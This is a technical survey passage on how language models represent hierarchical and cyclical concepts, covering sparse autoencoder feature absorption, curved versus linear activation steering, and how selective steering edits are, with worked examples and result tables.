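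Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between "sadness" and the difference between the two emotions was 0.68, far from a right angle. The team also added a control that shuffles the token vectors among the words. When they estimated the concepts from complete word lists, the shuffled vectors also passed the test, so the critics were right about the original version. When they estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, the cosine for shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2, while the cosine for real vectors stayed near zero. This is decent evidence that the right angles reflect meaning. The simplices have no comparable control, and four random points in thousands of dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron.

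In the later paper *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) accept the geometry but explain it more simply, by the tendency of words close together in WordNet to occur near each other in text. For a small tree of organisms, they fit the strength of this tendency as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of links between two words. This gives 0.17 for birds and fish, which are two links apart, and 0.01 for birds and trees, which are four links apart.

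In a matrix of these values for "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", the pattern that separates animals from plants has an eigenvalue of 2.11, and the pattern that separates birds from fish has an eigenvalue of 1.80. Vectors computed from such a matrix therefore show the broad division more strongly than the narrow one. Nava and Wyart prove that this ordering holds for whole binary trees, and found it in word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, and in Gemma 2B. In vectors built from the fitted curve alone, the steps from parent to child were also nearly at right angles to the parents. This arrangement may help keep "animal" separate from "dog versus cat", but its presence is therefore not evidence that the model uses it to do so.

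### Moving Tokyo to France

Testing whether a model relies on it requires edits inside the network. Sakata, Ito and colleagues made such edits in four open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (April 2026). The study covers five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they take the activation vector $s$ at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer, and the average vector $o$ over the tokens of "Japan" in a later one. Near each example, they approximate the model's own computation from $s$ to $o$ by its derivative. Averaging over the examples gives a linear map from child to parent:

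$$o \approx W s + b$$

Inverting the map from child to parent turns a parent concept into a direction in the space of the children's representations. For "part of Japan", the method computes $W^\dagger(o - b)$ for every example in Japan, where $W^\dagger$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest components of $W$. It then averages the results and scales the average to length 1. Each domain has a separate map for each level, such as city to country or country to region.

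The tests used branches of the hierarchy that the maps had never seen. For locations, the training data came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test data from Asia and Africa. Sakata and colleagues also kept only the items for which the model already knew the right parent. They then asked two things:

- Decoding: does the correct parent's direction have the largest dot product with the child's activation vector?
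- Steering: if one subtracts the old parent's direction and adds a new one at every layer, does the new parent become more probable than the old one?

In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding succeeded 75% of the time and steering 56%. The rates were 55% and 35% with a standard linear classifier, and random directions of the same length almost never worked. The steering criterion is lenient, since the new parent only has to rank above the old one. The new parent became the top answer among all choices in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. Across models and domains, decoding ranged from 53% to 98% and steering from 12% to 75%. The widest gap was for organisms in Qwen3 14B, with 80% decoding and 12% steering.

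The most informative experiment changes only the direct parent and then asks about more distant ancestors. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, it should stay in Eastern Asia and in Asia. If it moves to France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. These are the success rates for 361 locations in Llama 3.1 8B:

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
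| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

Ancestors change in response to an edit that never targets them, as expected if the vector for France contains a component for Europe. The "kept" figures alone don't show that an edit was precise, because a weak edit also leaves the ancestors unchanged. For example, directions computed by simple averaging preserved the shared ancestors 86–87% of the time but changed the country only 12–29% of the time.

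In the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country, which is odd for a hierarchy edited from the bottom. In at least a third of cases, the edit moved a place to a new continent without moving it to the intended country. The gap was larger for people in Llama 3.1 8B. When a person's new parent belonged to a different broader category, that category changed in 71% of cases and the direct parent in 4%, although there were only 28 people. The broad part of the edit evidently has more effect than the specific part. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change spreads step by step from parent to grandparent.

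### Features that fail to fire

SAEs learn without labels, so nothing in their training marks one concept as the parent of another. Two problems result.

Feature splitting is the milder problem. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Splitting lowers a concept's completeness score, but someone who finds all the features can still edit them together.

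Chanin and colleagues also identified feature absorption, in which the penalty on active features causes a specific feature to take over the role of a general one. An SAE could have one feature for "animal", with direction (1, 0, 0), and another for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, with direction (0, 1, 0). It would then represent a dog by activating both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second feature instead had the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, the SAE could represent a dog with that feature alone, at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the dog perfectly, so the penalty favours the second, in which the "animal" feature is inactive for dogs.

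In artificial data, the parent was active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. The sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) feature for the parent missed all the inputs that contained the child and no others, which amounted to a fifth of the parent's occurrences. When the same features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not fire on the word "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" fired and supplied the first-letter information. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine with the probe for "starts with S", but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer significantly affected the model's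 spelling answer.

*A Is for Absorption* reports feature absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption makes edits both less complete and less selective. Switching off the "starts with S" feature misses the word "short", because the "short" feature also encodes the word's first letter. Switching off the "short" feature therefore removes that spelling information too.

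Children can disappear too. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for the case where a family such as apple, banana and pear collapses into a shared direction for fruit. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, each differs from the parent by a residual of length $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Coding the children separately costs $\lambda k$. Using the parent alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, which is cheaper when

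$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.28 for ten, so large families of similar concepts are most at risk of collapse. In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations on held-out WordNet families of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. These results concern the dictionary's geometry and do not show how editing a collapsed family affects the model's output.

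### Dictionaries with a hierarchy built in

Changing an ordinary SAE's size or sparsity did not fix absorption, so researchers changed the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced an SAE with nested dictionaries. The first group of features has to reconstruct the activation vector alone, the first two groups have to reconstruct it together, and so on. If the first group contains "animal" but not "dog", its squared error on the dog vector (1, 1, 0) is 2 when "animal" stays off and 1 when it fires. Training therefore favors a general feature that fires on dogs, and the later feature only has to add the remaining difference. The nested version avoided absorption in the artificial setting where a standard SAE showed it.

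*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the design also substantially reduced absorption and splitting on Gemma-2-2B, with competitive reconstruction, and did well at removing targeted concepts. The design takes more compute to train. Nothing guarantees that the same important features will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity, which is a problem for anyone who wants to store a concept as a reusable unit.

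Nesting puts general features before specific ones but does not record which specific features belong to which general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds these links into the architecture, following the geometry described by Park and colleagues. Each general feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that feature is active and represents more specific features, such as breeds, in a low-dimensional subspace.

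*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) showed that earlier work had often misidentified parent-child pairs. The usual test counts one feature as another's parent if it is active almost every time the other is. A feature for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" passed as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it happened to be weakly active on those words. Another feature, which was active on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, passed as the parent of many others.

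Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a probe to find the child concept's true direction, $d_c^*$, and require both features' directions to point partly along it:

$$S = \min\left(d_c^{*\top} d_c,\; d_c^{*\top} d_p\right)$$

In the toy example, both products are 0.71 for "animal" and the step to "dog". For the political words, the product with the "time" feature was much lower, which shows that the pair is false. The Tree SAE lets a child feature fire only if its parent does, trains the levels jointly as in the nested design, and reassigns children that have stopped firing. It found substantially more genuine pairs than earlier SAEs and was comparable to Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting.

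A tree still gives each feature only one parent, but a concept can belong to more than one category. The word "short" begins with S and is also an adjective, and a dog is both a mammal and a pet. Sakata and colleagues' data also limit each feature to one parent, so neither study shows what happens to a concept with two parents.

### Parents as shared equations

In the signature theory, the equations that sibling concepts share describe their parent concept, and each child concept adds equations of its own. In the toy example, all animals satisfy $x_1 = 1$, and dogs also satisfy $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$.

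The work of Park and colleagues fits the description of a concept as a linear equation that its examples satisfy well, because they require every animal word to have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. Their estimation method looks for directions with this property, so the evidence comes from the scores of held-out words, which show that the equation holds approximately at the end of Gemma-2B. Matryoshka and Tree SAEs fit the description less directly, since their designers rewarded or required storing a child concept as an addition to its parent.

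The evidence is weaker for the theory's other route to general concepts, in which one layer's signatures become the next layer's examples. The maps of Sakata and colleagues run from a child in an earlier layer to its parent in a later one. But the prompt asks for the parent, so the model may be recalling that Tokyo is in Japan, without building "Japan" out of its cities. They also found no single procedure that works for every hierarchy. One map for all five domains steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully in 36% of cases, compared with 56% for separate maps, even though the domains had similar internal shapes by a topological measure.

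## Concepts laid out on curves

The days of the week come in a fixed order that repeats after Sunday, unlike tense and sentiment, which are independent of each other, or "dog" and "animal", which are nested. Months and hours also form cycles, while ages and quantities run from low to high without repeating. In several language models, the activation vectors for such concepts lie along a circle or an open curve. The whole curve could still be an editable unit, but an edit that follows it has to change direction along the way, and ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line.

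### Why a week becomes a circle

The shape probably comes from the training text. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the statistics of text reflect how close two days are in the week, and that these statistics shape a model's activation vectors.

A small calculation shows how this can produce a circle. Suppose the association between two days is 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. As with the co-occurrence matrix for birds, fish and flowers, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues dominate the vectors. The largest eigenvalue, 2.6, belongs to what all seven days have in common. Next come two waves that rise and fall once a week, a cosine and a sine, each with an eigenvalue of 1.35. Waves that repeat two or three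 times a week have eigenvalues of only 0.54 and 0.30. So the two strongest coordinates that distinguish the days are, for day number $a$ (counting Monday as 0),

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right)$$

These are seven evenly spaced points on a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses the same formula for networks that learn clock arithmetic. Ages don't wrap around, so the ends of their curve don't meet.

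### From Monday to Friday

Steering from one day to another means choosing a path between two average activation vectors, $h_0$ and $h_1$. Wurgaft and colleagues compare two paths:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $u$ is a position along the curve, and the function $s$ turns a position into an activation vector. The first formula averages the vectors. The second averages the positions and then looks up the vector for the result. On the ideal circle, with Monday at $u = 0$ and Friday at $u = 4$, the two paths are:

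| $t$ | Along the curve | Along the line | Distance of the line from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), Monday | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.25 | (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday | (0.52, −0.11) | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday | (0.05, −0.22) | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | (−0.90, 0.43), Thursday | (−0.43, −0.33) | 0.54 |
| 1 | (−0.90, −0.43), Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1 |

Halfway along the line, the point is close to the centre, where no day lies, and it points weakly towards the weekend. Suppose later layers score each day by multiplying the current point with that day's point and then by five. Halfway along the curve, Wednesday has a probability of 76%, and Tuesday and Thursday have 12% each. Halfway along the line, Saturday and Sunday have 29% each and Wednesday has less than 4%. (There is also a shorter way round the circle, backwards through Sunday and Saturday. The formula takes it if Friday's position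 is −3.)

A fixed steering vector also cannot move every day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which points between Wednesday and Thursday, so the vector for "one day later" moves Thursday backwards. A rotation by a seventh of a turn works for all seven days. The symmetry-based definition of disentanglement describes this kind of structure.

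### Testing the curves in Llama

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for these curves in Llama 3.1 8B using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They took the activation vector at the last token in layer 28, about three layers before the output, and reduced it to 64 numbers. They averaged the vectors for questions with the same correct answer, then joined the averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through each of them.

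A second spline described the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. After taking square roots of the probabilities, one can measure how different two outputs are by the ordinary distance between the lists. The study then ran three comparisons:

- Distances: how well do distances between activation vectors, measured along the curve or in a straight line, match distances along the output curve?
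- Steering: when the activation vector moves from one value to another in 50 steps, how far do the outputs stray from the output curve in total?
- Reverse test: if an optimiser searches for activation vectors that produce a chosen path along the output curve, how closely does the path it finds follow the activation curve? The score is an $R^2$, and the straight line between the same endpoints serves as a baseline.

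| Concept | Distance correlation (curve / line) | Straying of outputs (curve / line) | Reverse test (path found / line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Steering along the curve moved probability steadily through neighbouring values, while steering along the line made it jump between non-neighbouring ones. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value. On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with steering along the line as with steering along the curve.

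That factor may be somewhat too large, because curve steering changed only the 64 chosen components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation vector, while straight-line steering overwrote all 4,096 numbers. The reverse test avoids this problem because it compares paths inside the same 64 dimensions. Its result is good evidence that the curve matters causally, though the fit for ages is loose.

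The tasks also favour a close match between activations and outputs. The answer to each question is a value of the concept, and with three layers left, the network can do little with that value except output it. The condition of reach requires that a later sentence, or an answer in another language, also follow the edited day, and these tasks do not test that.

### A car on a hill

The same study includes a small video model that predicts the next frame of a simulation of a car rocking back and forth to escape a valley. The model encodes each frame as 64 numbers, and these encodings trace a curve as the car's position changes. The curve folds back on itself, so positions that are far apart can have encodings that are close together. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.996 with distances between the model's outputs, while straight-line distances between encodings had a correlation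 of 0.06.

The first number is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "outputs" in this comparison from the encoding, not from the model's frames. They measured the encoding's distance to points on the same curve, so some agreement was built in. The decoded frames are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination.

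### Moving one quantity and holding another

A smooth path from Monday to Friday shows that the curve controls which day the model predicts, but not that everything else stays the same. For the weekday task, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded only the probabilities of the seven days and the combined probability of all other tokens.

They did test two quantities at once in an artificial setting. They assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk on it. The model learned from this sequence which words were neighbours. A two-dimensional surface fitted to the activation vectors had one coordinate for rows and one for columns. Steering along either coordinate moved the predicted position in that direction and had little effect on the other. The result also held on a 9 × 9 cylinder. This is selectivity in the sense used so far, but the researchers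 already knew the two coordinates and had used them to fit the surface.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. The activation vectors for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay on one curve, and those for different spreads lay on another. A probe that separated means of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

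When Sarfati and colleagues steered from a mean of 300 towards 700 in a straight line, the predictions also became much more spread out on the way. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. Following a path through the probes' directions also worked, but only between about 300 and 500.

The bend is not an inevitable result of representing a mean. For an exact normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score (log-probability) of a number $x$ is, up to a constant that doesn't depend on $x$,

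$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,x^2$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, the scores change linearly with $\mu$, so averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the scores for a mean of 500 with the same spread. The steering took place at the last layer, where scores are a linear function of the activation vector apart from a rescaling of its length. If the model's predictions were perfectly normal, straight-line steering could therefore have shifted them without widening them. The widening must come from the way Llama's scores differ from those of a normal distribution.

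Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation vector for any combination of mean and spread by adding a step along one curve to a step along the other. The predictions were clearly wrong, and the formula helps explain why. In the formula, raising the mean by 200 adds 0.02 to the coefficient of $x$ when $\sigma$ is 100, but only 0.005 when $\sigma$ is 200. A step that raises the mean by 200 at the smaller spread would raise it by 800 at the larger one. An edit to the mean therefore has to take the spread into account, even if a researcher knows both curves precisely.

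### What lies between the days

A spline fitted through seven weekday averages also contains all the points between them, but the fit doesn't guarantee that the model uses those points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether it does, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering at layer 28 changed outputs smoothly, as before. Steering the weekday's token at layer 2 hardly changed outputs near each day but changed them quickly between days. The model seems to treat the day more as one of seven separate values than as a continuous quantity.

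They then looked for anything that the arcs between days might represent:

- Time of day: "late" modifiers did move the activation vector towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44–60 degrees between days. Phrases about weather had effects of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
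- Uncertainty: for sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to one of the two days' directions.
- Ordinary text: in excerpts from web pages, the preceding words shifted all seven days together, without turning them round the circle.

The result on uncertainty fits what Wurgaft and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B, where harder questions, with less certain answers, formed separate circles stacked into a rough cylinder. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circular arrangement is real, and note that the concept of weekdays has seven separate values. Colour or age might behave differently. They also caution that it is not yet proven that a model normally uses the regions where small changes have little effect.

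The signature theory would have the same problem. Like the signature for "morning", a degree-2 signature of the seven ideal points contains only the circle's equation, so points on the arcs between the days would also satisfy it. A signature of high enough degree would exclude the arcs, but it would describe only the sample, as with the three tall people.

The model may not calculate with the circle either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Llama model answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At the last token, they could reliably find a circle only from layers 22–25 onwards, after the sum was complete. Steering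 at layer 28 therefore changes what the model is about to say, but only after the model has worked out the answer in a different format.

### Traits with no known order

Weekdays have seven labels and an agreed order, but nobody has a list of intermediate values for honesty, so it's unclear what a natural halfway point would be. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested concepts such as refusal and flattery, which they say may need a different kind of description.

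Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, come closer to this case. They tested eight traits, including power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), humour and rudeness, in two small chat models. Their method starts from a polynomial kernel:

$$k(x, y) = (x^\top y + \gamma)^p, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } 3$$

For vectors of two numbers with $\gamma = 1$ and $p = 2$, the kernel equals the dot product of two lists of six monomials. These are the same monomials that appeared in the signature of the circle, apart from constant factors. Computing the kernel gives this product without writing out the lists, which matters when they would have millions of entries.

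However, the two methods keep opposite parts of nearly the same matrix. A signature keeps the polynomials that are zero on every example, while kernel principal component analysis, which Raval and colleagues use, subtracts the average and keeps the combinations that vary most. Raval and colleagues steer in a straight line in the space defined by these combinations, from the average of examples without the trait to the average of those with it. They then translate the result back into an activation vector, and because this translation is nonlinear, the path in the original space bends. Finally, they add back whatever part of the original vector the method could not represent.

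Steering along a curve did better than steering along a straight line in 10 of 16 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 1. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curve raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points and the straight line by 16. For rudeness in the same model, the straight line raised a judge's score by 85.7 points out of 100 and the curve by only 26.1. In Phi-3.5-mini, the curve did better for rudeness. The largest gap was for corrigibility in Phi, where the curve produced a gain of 93.4 points and the straight line 2.1. But the straight line moved none of the four multiple-choice behaviours in that model by more than 3 points, so its settings may have been poorly suited to the model.

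These results show that bending a path can help with abstract traits, at least in some models. But the fit used two groups of examples and no values in between, so it doesn't show that power-seeking lies on a curve as the days of the week do. The main scores also measure only the target trait, so they don't show whether a model that became more power-seeking also changed in other ways.

Needing labels is a limitation even for simple concepts. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the labelling by training an encoder to reproduce the differences between the model's outputs, which required only a list of the possible answers. For weekdays, its paths stayed 12 times closer to natural outputs than the better of two baselines, a straight line and a labelled spline. For months they stayed 2.4 times closer, but for letters and ages they strayed further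 than the better baseline. A version that used only activation vectors had almost no steering effect.

| Study | Side effects measured on | What the fit required | Abstract traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | the other coordinate, on artificial grids | correct answers, and the order or grid position of most values | none |
| Sarfati and colleagues | spread, when steering the mean | the mean behind each list of numbers | none |
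| Raval and colleagues | no other concept in the main results | examples with and without the trait | eight, but not honesty |
| Oozeer and colleagues | no other concept | a list of possible answers | none |

### The case for straight lines

Both formulas end at the same point, so someone who only wants the answer "Friday" doesn't need the curve. The difference matters for intermediate values and for vectors that must work from many starting points.

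A short step along a curve is nearly straight. On the ideal circle, the straight line from Monday to Tuesday stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre, while the line from Monday to Friday comes within 0.22. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that straight and curved paths between personas a model can adopt almost coincided where the region between them was nearly flat. In artificial data with adjustable curvature, Raval and colleagues found that the straight and curved methods performed about equally well when curvature was low.

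Some failures of ordinary steering may also have simpler remedies. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines how abruptly a model's behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector. This curvature of the response can be high even if the concept itself lies on a straight line. The paper's corrected method still adds one fixed vector, but first removes a small component that accounts for most of the curvature. Removing it shortened the vector by less than 3% in typical settings and reduced the curvature by a median factor of 4. Steering along the removed directions alone reversed the intended behaviour in 53–100% of cases.

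The length of the activation vector may also cause trouble. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes on seven models did almost as well when every activation vector had the same length, and probes given only the length did little better than guessing. If a concept depends mainly on direction, a method can rotate the vector towards the concept and adjust the vector's length separately, without fitting a curve to the concept's values.

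A concept can also be edited without choosing a shape for it. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to a model's attention weights, so that the effect on the activation vectors depends on the context. The average effect pointed in much the same direction as an ordinary steering vector for some concepts but not others. On a benchmark that scores the target concept, fluency and instruction-following together, the method beat prompting, the strongest reference method, in all six models tested. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the instruction-following score fell from 1.77 to 1.47 out of 2, so making the edit more flexible did not by itself protect the model's other behavior.

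## Whether steering one concept leaves the others alone

Most steering experiments, along lines or curves, measure the target concept and little else. Finding out what else changes requires text with labels for several concepts at once. Mueller and colleagues produced such text with a grammar that fixes four properties of every sentence:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
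- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is positive, about science, and written in the active voice and present tense. A grammar generated the 382,459 sentences like it in the training set, so the researchers could choose how often two properties occur together. For example, they could raise the correlation between "positive" and "science" in steps up to 1 by adding more positive sentences about science.

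They recorded activation vectors for these sentences in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained linear probes and four kinds of SAE on the vectors. The four were the standard SAE, which has a ReLU encoder; a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the *k* largest coefficients; SpADE, which assumes less about the shape of a concept; and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) by Joshi and others, which learns from paired differences. For comparison, they also used public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

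### One feature steered, eleven values measured

Correlational measures suggested that the SAE features were well disentangled, since most were sensitive to only one concept. Each concept, however, was spread across multiple features. A probe's performance generally levelled off when it could use about ten features, but with standard SAEs it was still improving at 50. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might change the target concept too little, but was unlikely to affect other concepts.

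For each of the eleven values, such as "science" or "past", they chose the feature whose activation correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes at the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Call the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$ $S_{ij}$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}$$

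where the sums cover only the values of other concepts. A drop in "fantasy" doesn't count against a feature for "science", because a sentence has only one domain. Selectivity is low if a feature changes many concepts, and independence is low if many features change the same concept. Neither score has an upper limit. An invented example with three values shows the difference:

| Feature steered | Change in "past" | Change in "positive" | Change in "science" | Selectivity |
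|---|---|---|---|---|
| past | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| positive | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| science | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.1 |
| **Independence** | 4 | 1 | 2.7 | |

Here the feature for "positive" is the most selective, but "positive" is the least independent value, because the feature for "science" also moves it.

In the real experiment, steering raised the target values as intended but also shifted many unrelated ones. The table gives the mean score, with the best single score in brackets:

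| SAE | Correlation in training data | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
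| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unrelated changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. This total overstates the problem because it covers many values and counts some changes twice, since a shift from present to past raises one value and lowers another. A feature for "science" has seven unrelated values (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so each moves by about half as much as the target on average, which is still a lot.

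The features hardly interacted. Mueller and colleagues call two features disjoint if steering both together has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. In the invented example, steering "past" and "science" together would then raise "positive" by 1 + 3 = 4. Sums like this predicted the measured changes with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case they report. So the side effects come from each feature separately, not from interference between features.

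The study's main weakness is that its probes may be unreliable on edited activations. Mueller and colleagues found that the probes were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others, but they checked this on unedited activations. An edit at five times a feature's normal maximum can push an activation vector far outside the range where anyone has checked the probe, so some of the measured spillover may be probe error. The study also tested only four categorical concepts, on sentences much simpler than normal text. Testing more concepts could only reveal more side effects, though, and simple sentences should have been an easy case.

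### From reading to writing

A feature's activation depends on the SAE's encoder, while steering adds a vector from the SAE's decoder. Correlational scores evaluate only the activation. A feature can therefore detect science perfectly even if its decoder vector points partly towards positive sentiment.

The SSAE results isolate this problem rather well. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer, which is also where the probes measure the outcome, so there is almost no computation between the edit and the measurement. Mean selectivity was still only 0.29 to 0.50, which means that the written vectors themselves overlapped with the directions the probes use for other concepts. (The perfect additivity of the SSAE features is also less surprising in this light, because a linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is always the sum of its responses to each.)

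Choosing features by their effect on the output doesn't obviously make steering more selective. Arad and others found in 2025 that the features that best detect a concept in the input are almost never the ones that best control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their influence on the final probe. The effects on the target became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly.

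Later layers can add side effects to an edit made in an earlier one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects across 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and conciseness, using an ordinary steering vector for each. In each of three models, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. The researchers then generated about 128,000 steered replies per model and had another language model score each reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

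Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. Some of these side effects are not failures of selectivity, since a reply can hardly become more concise without explaining less. A single pattern, from terse replies to elaborate ones, explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. The strongest pattern in unsteered replies explained only 8.6–10%, so steering seems to make behaviours vary together more than they do in normal use.

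The side effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. The angle between two steering vectors can't explain the opposite signs, since it is the same in both directions. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

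Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating what later layers do to the edit. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation vector a few layers on from the one at the steering layer, using only unsteered text. If $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$ and $r_j$ is the probe for behaviour $j$ at the later layer, the predicted side effect is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

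In the toy network from the first section, tense is (1, 0), sentiment is (0, 1), and warmth depends on sentiment plus half of tense. If a later layer stores warmth where sentiment used to be, then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Steering tense gives $W(1, 0) = (1, 0.5)$, so the reading of the probe on the second number changes by 0.5. Steering sentiment gives $(0, 1)$, which leaves the tense probe's reading unchanged.

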